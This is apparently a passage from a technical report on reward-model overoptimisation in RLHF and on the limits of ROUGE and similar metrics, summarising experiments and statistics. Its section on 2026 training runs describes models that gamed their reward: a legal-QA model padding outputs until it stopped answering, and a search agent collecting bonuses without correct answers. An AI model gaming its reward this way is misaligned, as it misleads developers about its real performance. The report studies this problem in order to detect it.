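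The team placed best-of-N on these curves using the same formula as the Reddit project, KL = log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 5.9 nats for N = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for N = 60,000. They chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. The formula is actually an upper bound on the KL divergence, and it overstates the divergence when many samples tie. In the three-summary example, the true KL divergence at N = 1,000 is only 4.3 nats.

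RL used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a limit of 10 nats restricts RL much more than best-of-N. The two methods looked more alike when the gold score was plotted against the small reward model's score, although RL reached a somewhat higher peak. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

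The experiment probably understates the problem in one respect. The small models learned from a judge that was right by definition, so the results leave out cases where people prefer a bad output. The gold judge and the small models also shared a type of architecture, so their mistakes may be more alike than those of a reward model and a person.

### More data and other curve shapes

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much extra labels help. They trained reward models of 0.6B to 4B parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70B reward model. For each model, they ran best-of-N on new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average quality. More labels raised this peak, but with sharply diminishing returns. The peak grew roughly in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons,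 and that quantity rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues' theory suggests that the KL limit should grow with log M. A lower limit misses some possible improvement, and a higher one is likely to cause overoptimisation. This study also had no human judges, and it didn't train any policies. They instead approximated RL with a KL penalty by reweighting responses they had already sampled.

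DPO is vulnerable too, even though it has no separate reward model. The 2024 study of direct alignment methods found that the RL formula above also described those methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. But the evidence for the formula's exact shape is weak, because a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

Wahi reports that Khalaf and colleagues (2025) found three patterns other than a rise and then a fall in quality for selection methods such as best-of-N: steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. Swapping the true qualities of the "good" and "bad" summaries in the three-summary example produces the last pattern. The common high-scoring summary is then poor, and the rare one is excellent. Average quality falls from −0.20 to −0.94 at N = 16 and recovers to +0.26 at N = 1,000. The scores are the same as before the swap, so the score curve alone can't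 distinguish the two cases.

### Two training runs from 2026

Two published logs from 2026 show reward rising while accuracy on held-out questions fell. Both runs used a reward formula written by the developers, with no human feedback.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026) set out to produce this failure in *Better Call Reward*. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, rewarding it for citations, legal jargon and length, but not for correct answers. During training, the reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

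The share of outputs with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, but outputs could not exceed 256 tokens. The model therefore wrote up to the limit and often reached it before giving the answer, which had to come last. A KL penalty with a β of 0.02 did not prevent this.

Sahoo and Shenk also logged a measure of correctness during training, and it barely moved. A right answer scored +1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0. On the held-out questions, the model went from 50% right and 40% wrong, an average of 0.10, to about 7% right and 4% wrong, an average of 0.03. An independent check can therefore miss a collapse if it gives nearly the same score for not answering as for guessing.

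*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes the other run, which attempted to train a useful search agent. The reward combined overlap with the correct answer, a bonus for using the retrieved passages, and penalties for excessive searches, repeated searches and invalid actions. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. The agent could earn the bonus and avoid the penalties without answering correctly. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about whether the reward was still rising at step 1,302, so the figures for step 1,000 are more reliable than those for step 1,302.

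These runs show that the pattern occurs in real training logs. They are weaker evidence of how quickly it would appear in RLHF, because a reward model trained on people's choices would probably penalise a missing answer.

### KL limits, new reward models and combined scores

A KL limit can stop a run before quality falls, but it doesn't improve the reward model. When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty worked like early stopping. It also raised the small reward model's score at a given KL divergence without a measurable gain in the gold score, though they cautioned that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

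KL divergence also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. In the three-summary example, a policy that always writes the good summary is 1.6 nats from the starting model. A policy that writes the bad summary a fifth of the time, and is otherwise unchanged, is 0.9 nats away. A limit of 1 nat would rule out the better policy and allow the worse one.

Collecting new labels on the policy's own outputs deals with the cause more directly, since the reward model can learn about the outputs it has been overrating. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of splitting a run into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round covers a distance of d/k, and adding up the rounds gives:

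R(d) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The gain is b·d·log k. With the invented constants a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, four rounds would raise the gold score at 28 nats from 1.59 to 3.79. This calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and it ignores the cost of the new labels.

Stiennon and colleagues did something similar. They added about 17,600 comparisons between training the reward model in their overoptimisation test and training the final one. Roughly 12,000 of these included a summary from a PPO policy trained against the earlier model. They did not separate the effect of these labels from the effects of more data and better settings. New reward models also have their own mistakes, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a policy may adapt to the repaired model.

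Combining several reward models helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose a second model gives the bad summary its correct score of −1. The average of the two scores is then 0.5, below the good summary's 1, so best-of-N will choose the good one whenever both are available. If both models give the bad summary a 2, as can happen when they learned from the same labels, averaging doesn't help. One paper that Aouad and colleagues cite concludes that combining models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

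Another option is to change how the parts of a reward are combined. Verma multiplied the bonus and penalties by a factor that is zero for a completely wrong answer and grows as the answer improves, and reported that the exploitation stopped. This works when software can check the answer, which is rarely possible in RLHF tasks.

### Warning signs and outside checks

The reward curve does not show when quality peaks. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the small reward models' scores kept rising roughly in proportion to d at high KL divergences, while the gold score fell.

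Other signals can reveal particular problems. Output length was informative in the legal run, where the average rose from 136 tokens at step 5 to about 250 over the second half of training, just below the limit of 256. The share of outputs with a usable answer would have been even more informative. Wang and colleagues describe two less obvious signals:

- **Stress tests of the reward model** change the formatting or damage the content of the policy's outputs during training. If the score responds strongly to formatting but hardly at all to damaged content, recent gains in reward are suspect.
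- **Energy loss** is a sharp drop in the size of the activations in the policy's final layer, relative to the starting model. It may mean that the policy is ignoring the prompt and relying on a template that scores well.

Both are reasons to investigate, but neither measures quality. They become less reliable if developers add them to the training objective, because the policy can then learn to satisfy them as well.

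The most reliable protection is to have people compare checkpoints from several KL divergences. If the reward keeps rising while the win rate levels off or falls, the best policy is probably an earlier one. The comparison has to rely on a measure that training did not optimise. Another automatic score can help, but it can fail in the same way if developers use it to select outputs. In the Reddit project, quality peaked earlier and at a lower level when best-of-N sampling selected outputs by ROUGE than when it used the reward models.

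Choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate is a mild form of optimisation, and it biases that win rate upwards. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true win rate of 60%, and a developer measures each with 200 independent comparisons. Each result has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the highest of the ten will be around 65% on average. Re-evaluating the chosen checkpoint on fresh prompts removes this bias from the final figure.

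## How ROUGE is computed and what it ignores

ROUGE needs only a reference text for each prompt, not a reward model or human comparisons, so it offers a cheap independent check on a training run. Chin-Yew Lin published it in 2004 to score summarisation systems. The name stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation and echoes BLEU, the "bilingual evaluation understudy" that an IBM team had proposed for machine translation. In *Bleu*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2001) pointed out that human evaluation could take weeks or months, while developers wanted to check the effect of changes every day. They meant their metric to fill in for human judges between full evaluations.

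### The formulas

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that an output shares with the reference. If a word occurs three times in one text and twice in the other, it counts as two matches:

M = Σ min(count in output, count in reference), summed over distinct words

For an output of n words and a reference of m words:

precision = M / n

recall = M / m

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2M / (n + m)

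Precision is the share of the output's words that match, and recall is the share of the reference's words that match. F1 is low if either is low. Recent papers such as *Automatic Generation of Highlights for Academic Paper Via Prompt-based Learning* (2026) report F1, often multiplied by 100.

ROUGE-2 applies the same formulas to pairs of adjacent words, so a five-word text has four pairs. For ROUGE-L, M is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

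F1 is meant to stop long outputs from scoring well on recall alone, but it only partly does so. Adding a word raises the expected ROUGE-1 F1 whenever the word's chance of matching is more than half the current score. At an F1 of 0.30, a 16% chance is enough, so padding an output with common words can raise its score.

### A worked example

Suppose the reference is "the dog bit the man". Output A is "the man bit the dog", and output B is "a man was bitten by his dog".

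| Output | Metric | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ROUGE-1 | 5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 1.00 |
| A | ROUGE-2 | 3 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| A | ROUGE-L | 3 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 0.60 |
| B | ROUGE-1 | 2 | 2/7 | 2/5 | 0.33 |
| B | ROUGE-2 | 0 | 0/6 | 0/4 | 0 |
| B | ROUGE-L | 1 | 1/7 | 1/5 | 0.17 |

Output A contains exactly the reference's words, so its ROUGE-1 is perfect. It also shares three of the four word pairs ("the dog", "bit the" and "the man"), and its longest common subsequence is "the bit the". Output B shares only "man" and "dog" with the reference, in the opposite order, so its longest common subsequence is one word. A scores higher on all three metrics, although only B keeps the reference's meaning that the dog bit the man.

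The software's settings can change these numbers a lot. Some versions remove stop words, very common words such as "the" and "was". The reference then becomes "dog bit man", A becomes "man bit dog" and B becomes "man bitten dog". A's ROUGE-2 falls from 0.75 to 0, and the two outputs tie on both ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. Another common setting strips regular endings, so that "barked" matches "barks", but "bitten" still doesn't match "bit". ROUGE scores from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same settings.

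### Several references

Suppose a second person described the same event, also correctly, as "the man was bitten by the dog". If we score the same two outputs against this reference alone, B beats A on ROUGE-1 (0.71 to 0.67), ROUGE-2 (0.50 to 0.40) and ROUGE-L (0.71 to 0.67).

With both references, the software can take each output's highest or average score. A wins on all three metrics with the average. With the highest score, A still wins on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, but B wins on ROUGE-L, by 0.71 to 0.67. A third method adds up the matches and the word counts over all the references before dividing.

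The number of references also affects the score. Papineni and colleagues scored one human translator's work with BLEU and got 0.26 against two references and 0.35 against four.

### BLEU and BERTScore

BLEU measures precision by finding the share of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that appear in a reference, then taking the geometric mean of the four shares. It has no recall term because good references may use different synonyms, and an output shouldn't contain them all. To stop very short outputs from scoring well, BLEU multiplies the mean by e^(1 − r/c) if the outputs' total length, c, is less than the references' total length, r. It pools its counts over a whole test set and is unreliable for single sentences. Both A and B would score 0 against the first reference, since neither shares a four-word sequence with it.

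*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) introduced a metric that compares tokens by meaning rather than spelling. A language model turns each token into a vector that depends on the words around it. Recall is the average similarity between each reference token and the most similar token in the output, and precision is the same calculation with the output and reference swapped. With several references, BERTScore takes the highest score. Unlike ROUGE, BERTScore gives credit for synonyms. For the reference "people like foreign cars", ROUGE-1 is 0.25 for the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars" but 0.44 for "people like visiting places abroad", which has a different meaning.

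### Word order and meaning

ROUGE-1 ignores word order. Zmandar, El-Haj and Rayson (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization*, swapped neighbouring words in machine-made summaries of British companies' annual reports. The swaps never changed the ROUGE-1 score, but they lowered the ROUGE-2 score every time and the ROUGE-L score 98% of the time. They lowered BERTScore only 63% of the time, so ROUGE-2 seems to be the better measure of word order.

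In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues used pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", and checked whether each metric gave higher scores to true paraphrases. On their scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ROUGE-L fell from 0.74 on ordinary pairs of questions to 0.54 on these pairs, while BERTScore fell only from 0.76 to 0.69. So ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores change when word order changes, but they are poor at distinguishing changes that reverse the meaning from harmless ones.

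ROUGE also ignores the prompt, which contains the text that the model had to summarise. Suppose someone writes in a post that she moved to Leeds in April, and the reference is "she moved to Leeds in spring". The outputs "she moved to Leeds in April" and "she moved to Leeds in August" get identical scores on all three metrics, although only the first is true.

### How much of the score is shared information

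*Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality* (Deutsch and Roth, 2020) measured how much of a summary's ROUGE score comes from information it shares with the reference. The paper used machine summaries from a 2008 evaluation, in which experts had marked the phrases that expressed the same information as phrases in the references. On average, only 25% of the ROUGE-1 score came from words in such phrases, even though Deutsch and Roth resolved every ambiguous match in ROUGE's favour. The figure for BERTScore was 15%.

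They also sorted the matches by grammatical type. Words that indicate the topic, such as nouns and verbs, accounted for about 70% of the ROUGE-1 score, and stop words accounted for 55%. These categories overlap because a noun phrase can include "the". Matches in which a verb and its subject or object appeared together accounted for about 2%. This category misses anything the output expresses in other words, so the experts' 25% is a better estimate of the shared information. By either estimate, a high ROUGE-1 score is mostly evidence that the output is about the right topic.

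ROUGE can still rank systems correctly, but it can understate the difference between them. Deutsch and Roth compared an older summarisation model with a newer one and found that ROUGE-1 rose by 7%, from 39.2 to 41.9, while the equivalent score for whole subject–verb–object combinations rose by 22%, from 5.8 to 7.1. The ROUGE-1 gain was smaller because ROUGE-1 also counts the topic words and stop words that both models got right.

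### How much the choice of reference matters

Most summarisation datasets have only one reference per text, so a score depends on who happened to write it. Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *References Matter*, measured this dependence on three datasets that have several human summaries of each text:

- **SummEval:** 100 news articles with 11 summaries each, one taken from the news site and ten written by crowdworkers
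- **GUMSum:** 48 documents from 12 genres, with five summaries each
- **DUC2004:** 489 news articles, most with four summaries of at most 75 characters

Human summaries of the same text, scored against each other, averaged a ROUGE-L of 28.5 out of 100 on SummEval, 27.5 on GUMSum and 24.9 on DUC2004. People who summarise the same text well evidently choose quite different words, so a ROUGE-L of 28 doesn't mean an output is bad.

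Scores also varied widely between human summaries of the same text. On SummEval, the best- and worst-scoring human summaries of an article were about 35 ROUGE-1 points apart on average, while the outputs of 20 summarisation models spanned less than 20 points. The two ranges aren't strictly comparable because the reference sets differed slightly. Some of the human range may also come from the news site's own summaries, which scored below nearly all the models' outputs when Casola and colleagues compared them with the crowdworkers' summaries. Even so, a two-point gain in ROUGE-1 on a handful of texts is very weak evidence that a model has improved.

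Averaging over a whole dataset removes some of this noise, but not enough to make rankings dependable. The team picked one reference per text at random, ranked the models, and repeated this 100 times. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The averages were:

| Metric | SummEval (20 models) | GUMSum (4 models) | DUC2004 (4 models) |
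|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

A tau of 0.51 means that about three quarters of model pairs are in the same order in both rankings and the rest are reversed. Two teams with equally reasonable references could therefore disagree on which model is better in about one comparison in four. The near-perfect agreement on DUC2004 may come from its strict length limit.

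Casola and colleagues recommend model-based metrics when there is only one reference. The evidence is good for BLEURT, a language model fine-tuned on human judgements, but weaker for BERTScore, which was less stable than ROUGE on two of the three datasets. The results for GUMSum and DUC2004 are imprecise because four models form only six pairs, so reversing the order of one pair changes tau by 0.33.

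ROUGE works better with more references. On SummEval, when each summary received its highest score across the references, ROUGE needed five to ten references per text to become as stable as BERTScore with one. Averaging the scores worked better, and ROUGE-L overtook BERTScore once there were more than three references. But references are expensive, and Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-ReSum*, call the cost prohibitive, especially in specialised fields. Language models could write extra references cheaply, but their summaries vary less than people's, so they may not cover the range of good answers.

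ROUGE is still widely used despite these limitations. Casola and colleagues surveyed summarisation papers from three language-processing conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found that 79% used ROUGE, while 44% used BERTScore. Both shares would be slightly higher if the survey had excluded papers without experiments. The practice has continued, and *Preserving What Matters* (2026) catalogues the failures of evaluations that pair ROUGE with an LLM judge.

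### When closeness to a reference means quality

All these scores rest on the assumption that an output is better the closer it is to what a person wrote. Papineni and colleagues stated this as the central idea of BLEU, and their first test supported it. BLEU ranked three translation programs and two human translators in the same order as human judges did. However, the differences in quality were large, and the best human translator scored nearly five times as high as the worst program.

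The assumption is most reasonable when the task leaves little choice of wording, as in extractive summarisation, where the model copies passages from the source. In the annual-report dataset, the references are themselves passages from the reports, so a missing word usually is a mistake, and Zmandar and colleagues conclude that ROUGE suits this kind of summary better than freely worded ones. It also helps if there are several good references and the outputs are clearly worse than those references. ROUGE can then show whether a model has learned the basics of a task, such as covering the right topic at roughly the right length.

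Judging outputs by their similarity to references becomes much less reasonable once the outputs are as good as the references. Three students of computational linguistics rated the GUMSum summaries for Casola and colleagues without knowing who or what had written them. They chose the summary by Claude 3.5, a language model, as the best 17% of the time, compared with 9% for the average human summary. A model that wrote more like the human references would have scored higher on ROUGE, but the students might have liked its summaries less.

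RLHF often produces a policy whose outputs are better than the references. In the Reddit project, the usual reference is the poster's own summary, which labellers tended to like less than the tuned policies' summaries. An exact copy of the poster's summary would score 1.0 on every ROUGE metric, and any better summary would score lower. ROUGE is closer to the goal of supervised fine-tuning, which aims to reproduce the reference.

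Developers can also use ROUGE as the reward in reinforcement learning. *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026) describes a model for summarising long documents that was trained this way, using GRPO with a length penalty. Its ROUGE-L was 0.07 to 0.14 higher than that of a version trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Because training rewarded ROUGE directly, this gain shows that the optimisation worked, but it is weak evidence that the summaries improved.

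## ROUGE compared with human preference

ROUGE is useful for judging the result of RLHF only if people usually choose the output that shares more words with the reference. One study of summaries from an RLHF policy found that they did so half the time, which is no better than chance. Another study, of chat answers, found that people preferred the answer with the higher score on BLEU, a related metric, in about three quarters of pairs when the references were very good.

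### Why overlap and preference separate

Supervised fine-tuning moves a model's wording closer to the references, but nothing in RLHF keeps it there. Even the KL penalty compares the policy with the starting model, not the references. The policy's wording can therefore drift from the references whether its outputs improve or get worse.

Once the outputs are better than the references, an improvement can lower the ROUGE score. Suppose a 30-word summary shares 12 words with a 30-word reference, which gives a ROUGE-1 F1 of 24/60 = 0.40. The reference leaves out the question the poster wanted answered. If the policy learns to add that question in eight words, none of which are in the reference, the score drops to 24/68 = 0.35.

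The ROUGE score also depends on which of many good answers is used as the reference. Averaging over a dataset reduces this noise, but that doesn't help when comparing two outputs for a single prompt.

ROUGE-1 gives every matching word the same weight. Stiennon and colleagues describe a summary that mentioned a crush on a girl and then wrongly stated that the poster "don't still like her". A labeller corrected it by deleting "don't". This raised the reward model's score by 0.64, which implies that people would prefer the corrected version 65% of the time. Suppose the summary shares 8 words with a 25-word reference that doesn't contain "don't". The deletion shortens the summary from 21 words to 20 and raises ROUGE-1 from 0.348 to 0.356. Deleting any other unmatched word would have had the same effect.

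### Agreement with labellers on single pairs

Stiennon and colleagues measured how often ROUGE and other simple metrics picked the summary a labeller preferred. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model with the same sampling settings, so a metric couldn't do well just by giving the better model's summaries higher scores. The last column covers news articles, summarised by a model the team had fine-tuned on a news dataset.

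| Agreement with a labeller | 1.3B starting model | 6.7B starting model | 6.7B policy | 6.7B news model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% | 66.9% |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% | 66.5% |
| ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% | 55.2% |
| Choosing the longer summary | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% | 62.4% |
| Choosing the one that copies more | 58.0% | 56.4% | 52.7% | 49.6% |

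On the starting models' summaries, ROUGE predicted human preference better than chance, but only about as well as choosing the longer summary or the one that copied more from the post. On the policy's summaries, ROUGE did no better than chance, and choosing the longer summary worked better.

Length only partly explains ROUGE's agreement with labellers. On pairs from the 6.7B starting model, ROUGE scored the longer summary higher 60.2% of the time, and labellers preferred it 56.9% of the time. If that shared tendency were the only connection between them, they would have agreed on 51.4% of pairs (0.602 × 0.569 + 0.398 × 0.431), but they agreed on 56.9%.

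The policy's pairs were also harder to judge, which could explain some of ROUGE's decline. A rough estimate assumes that ROUGE picks the majority's favourite equally often for the 6.7B starting model and the policy. If labellers split in the same proportion on every pair from a given model, the drop in their agreement with each other from 70.8% to 60.4% means that the split went from 82–18 to 73–27. ROUGE's agreement with a single labeller should then fall from 56.9% to 54.9%. If labellers are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, ROUGE's agreement should fall to 53.5%.

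ROUGE's actual figure, 49.9%, is below both predictions. For the reward model, the same calculation predicts between 59.9% and 63.9%, and the actual figure was 62.3%. Harder pairs can therefore explain all of the reward model's decline, but probably not all of ROUGE's. The evidence that ROUGE declined more than harder pairs would explain is moderate, because the standard error is 2.1 points for ROUGE's figure and 5.9 points for the labellers' agreement with each other.

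### Average scores of whole models

A metric that is weak on single pairs of outputs can still show which of two models is better, which is usually what a developer wants to know. If the better model's output gets the higher ROUGE score on 55% of prompts, that model will almost certainly score higher on most of a set of 1,000 prompts. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research in which ROUGE scores averaged over many documents ranked summarisation systems reliably, but scores on a single document hardly separated good summaries from mediocre ones.

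Averaging removes random error but not systematic error, such as a penalty for departing from the references. In the Reddit project, the RLHF policies had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised models, even though labellers preferred the policies' summaries. Both the ROUGE comparison and the human evaluations used a temperature of zero, at which the model always picks its most probable next token. At higher temperatures, where sampling is more random, the policies had higher ROUGE scores than the supervised models. A developer relying on ROUGE could therefore reach opposite conclusions about RLHF from the same models, depending on the temperature.

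An example from the project shows the same small gap. For a post about a first date at the beach, the 6.7B supervised model's summary has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.48 against the poster's own summary, and the 6.7B policy's has 0.45. The supervised summary repeats the poster's two closing questions almost word for word. The policy's summary mentions that this is the poster's first ever date and that they will cycle there, details that the poster's own summary leaves out.

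ROUGE was more useful when the team tested the models on CNN/DM, a dataset of CNN and Daily Mail articles. It correctly ranked the policies tuned on Reddit posts above the supervised models trained on the same posts. But a 6.7B model fine-tuned on CNN/DM's reference summaries scored much higher on ROUGE than the 6.7B policy, although labellers rated the two almost equally, at 5.40 and 5.25 out of 7. The fine-tuned model had learned the length and style of the references, and its summaries averaged 300 characters, compared with 175 for the policy's.

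The CNN/DM references are also not very good. They come from the "highlights" that the news sites printed with their articles. Labellers rated them 5.54 on average, compared with 6.23 for an article's first three sentences. Part of that gap comes from length, since the three sentences were about 50% longer, but they still scored slightly higher, at 5.68, after a correction for length.

Stiennon and colleagues checked 143 of these comparisons for labelling mistakes. In 20 of them, labellers had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher than the highlights. Of those 20 sets of highlights, 13 omitted a key point, often because their writers assumed that the reader had seen the headline, and 10 included information that wasn't in the article.

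One of the project's sample articles illustrates the effect on ROUGE. A Dutch firm had hired pole-dancing robots for an event in London, but the highlights mention only what the robots are made of and who created them. Applying the ROUGE-1 formula to the published summaries gives:

| Summary | ROUGE-1 F1 | Labeller's rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The highlights themselves | 1.00 | 3 |
| 6.7B model fine-tuned on highlights | 0.63 | 4 |
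| T5, an 11B model fine-tuned on highlights | 0.33 | 7 |
| First three sentences of the article | 0.15 | 7 |
| 6.7B policy tuned on Reddit posts | 0.05 | 5 |

The policy's summary explains in one sentence who hired the robots and why, and shares only the word "robots" with the highlights. The fine-tuned model reproduced both the reference's choice of facts and its wording. This is a single article with one rating per summary, so it shows how a poor reference distorts the scores but not how often that happens.

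### What happens when training rewards ROUGE

Optimising for ROUGE is a harder test of the metric. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N sampling with the 1.3B starting model, choosing the summary with the highest ROUGE score from up to 2,048 samples. The KL divergence of the selected summaries from the starting model is at most 6.6 nats. They did the same with three reward models, and labellers compared the selected summaries with the references.

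With ROUGE, overoptimisation set in sooner and at a substantially lower level of quality, and quality then seemed to fall much faster. ROUGE matched labellers on 57.7% of pairs from this model, so a little selection by ROUGE should help slightly, which is consistent with the initial gain.

Earlier research had found similar problems with using reinforcement learning to maximise ROUGE. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) compared a model trained purely to maximise ROUGE, one trained with ordinary supervised learning and one trained on a mixture of the two objectives. For 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles, five crowdworkers rated each summary without knowing which model had written it. The pure ROUGE model had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the least readable summaries. The mixed model was rated best on both readability and relevance,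 and it also had a higher ROUGE score than the supervised model.

The supervised part of the mixed objective probably kept the sentences fluent, much as a KL penalty keeps a policy close to its starting model. ROUGE was harmful as the only objective but useful when combined with the supervised one. However, the raters saw the reference as well as the article, which may have made them favour summaries that resembled the reference.

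Böhm and colleagues looked at why ROUGE makes a poor reward. They used existing ratings of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 news articles, with five crowdworkers rating each summary. The correlation between ROUGE-1 and the average rating was only 0.30. They called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and it ranked in the top two for its article. Of the summaries that scored as good on ROUGE-1, 39% met this definition.

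By that definition, no more than about two summaries in five can be good, so random guessing could do almost as well. The summaries that people rated highest had about the same average ROUGE-2 as lower-rated ones. This matters for RLHF because evaluating a policy that already writes well requires a metric that can separate very good outputs from decent ones.

The team then trained a reward model on the ratings. It identified good summaries with 56% precision and didn't need references. To compare it with ROUGE as a training signal, they took an existing summariser, trained it once with each reward and asked three people to rate summaries of 20 articles from 1 to 3:

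| Training reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Average human rating | Share of articles with the higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% |
| Learned from ratings | 39.2 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% |

People judged the version with lower ROUGE scores to be clearly better. Six of the 20 summaries from the ROUGE-trained version contained redundant sentences, compared with two from the other version.

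In a second test, on 30 articles, the ranking by ROUGE was the exact reverse of the ranking by people. The system with the highest ROUGE-1 (41.5) had an average human rating of 1.66, the next (40.0) 2.27, and the one trained on the learned reward (39.6) 2.52. The first system's summaries were about 10 tokens longer than the others, which Böhm and colleagues think explains its advantage on ROUGE. Both tests are small, and they show that training on a learned reward works better than training on ROUGE, but not that training on ROUGE makes a model worse than it was before.

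The summariser in the first test is a success for ROUGE. Chen and Bansal (2018) introduced it in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* and trained it with a ROUGE reward. Three crowdworkers per article ranked its summaries of 100 articles against those of an earlier supervised system, and they found the new system's more relevant and more readable. Reinforcement learning trained only the part that selects sentences from the article, while ordinary supervised learning trained a second part to rewrite them. The policy therefore had little opportunity to raise its ROUGE score by writing garbled text. The two systems also differed in design, so the reward may not account for all of the improvement.

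The evidence suggests that optimising for ROUGE alone brings smaller gains than optimising for a good learned reward, and that these gains turn into losses sooner. The Google Cloud and DeepLearning.AI course claims that optimising an RLHF model for ROUGE makes it worse, and more so with more optimisation. This is too strong as a general rule, because quality initially rose when Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries by ROUGE, and the mixed objective in the 2017 experiment improved on supervised learning. However, none of these studies trained an RLHF model further on ROUGE, so they don't test the course's claim directly.

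### Chat answers with strong references

The best evidence in favour of overlap metrics comes from chat. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They had other language models write reference answers, then checked how often the user preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score.

| Method | Agreement with users |
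|---|---|
| Choosing the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU with one reference from a weak 0.5B model | 60.9% |
| BLEU with one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | Over 72% |
| BLEU with five references from strong models | 74.2% |
| 8B reward model | 76.7% |
| 27B reward model | 75.6% or 77.6% |

The paper gives the lower figure for the 27B reward model in its introduction and the higher one in its results section, and its tables don't show which is correct. Either way, BLEU came within a few points of reward models trained on large sets of human preferences. With 889 pairs, the standard error of each figure is about 1.5 points. ROUGE-L and BERTScore did about as well as BLEU when all three used a single reference from Claude, so the result isn't specific to BLEU.

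Length explains only part of BLEU's success, since BLEU with five references beat the length rule by nine points. BLEU can also reward correct facts and formats. For example, one prompt asked for the world population in 2000, in both Ukrainian and English. The preferred answer had a higher BLEU score partly because it shared the figure 6.1 and the two language headings with the reference.

The result looks very different from the one for Reddit summaries, but so were the conditions. The Reddit references were worse than the policy's summaries, whereas the references here came from models much stronger than the 2023 chatbots that users compared. Most Arena pairs contain answers from two different models, which probably differ more in quality than two samples from one policy. Chang and colleagues had also removed ties. The length rule reached 65.1% here, compared with 54–57% on the Reddit pairs,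 which suggests that the Arena pairs were easier to judge by simple means.

The references also had to be a suitable length. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model, were 4.5 times as long as the answers, and BLEU's agreement with users dropped to 69.5%. Claude's references were 1.6 times as long. Across the reference models, the correlation between this length gap and BLEU's agreement with users was −0.78. In a larger sample of about 18,000 prompts, BLEU compared well with reward models on writing and code but did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where the same correct answer can take many forms.

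### Training a chat model on BLEU

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. They trained three models on 5,000 prompts, chosen because the untrained models' answers had especially low BLEU scores. The references came from an existing dataset, and people had written nearly half of those in the pool from which the team drew the prompts. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored the trained models' answers on four benchmarks. The average scores out of 100 were:

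| Model | Before training | Supervised, one pass | Supervised, 1,250 steps | GRPO with 8B reward model | GRPO with BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

Training with BLEU as the reward improved all three models. The 7B Qwen model gained nearly 90% as much as it did with the reward model, and the 3B model about 60% as much. The Llama model did slightly better with BLEU than with the reward model. Random rewards barely changed the 7B Qwen model and made the 3B model worse, so the BLEU scores must have carried real information.

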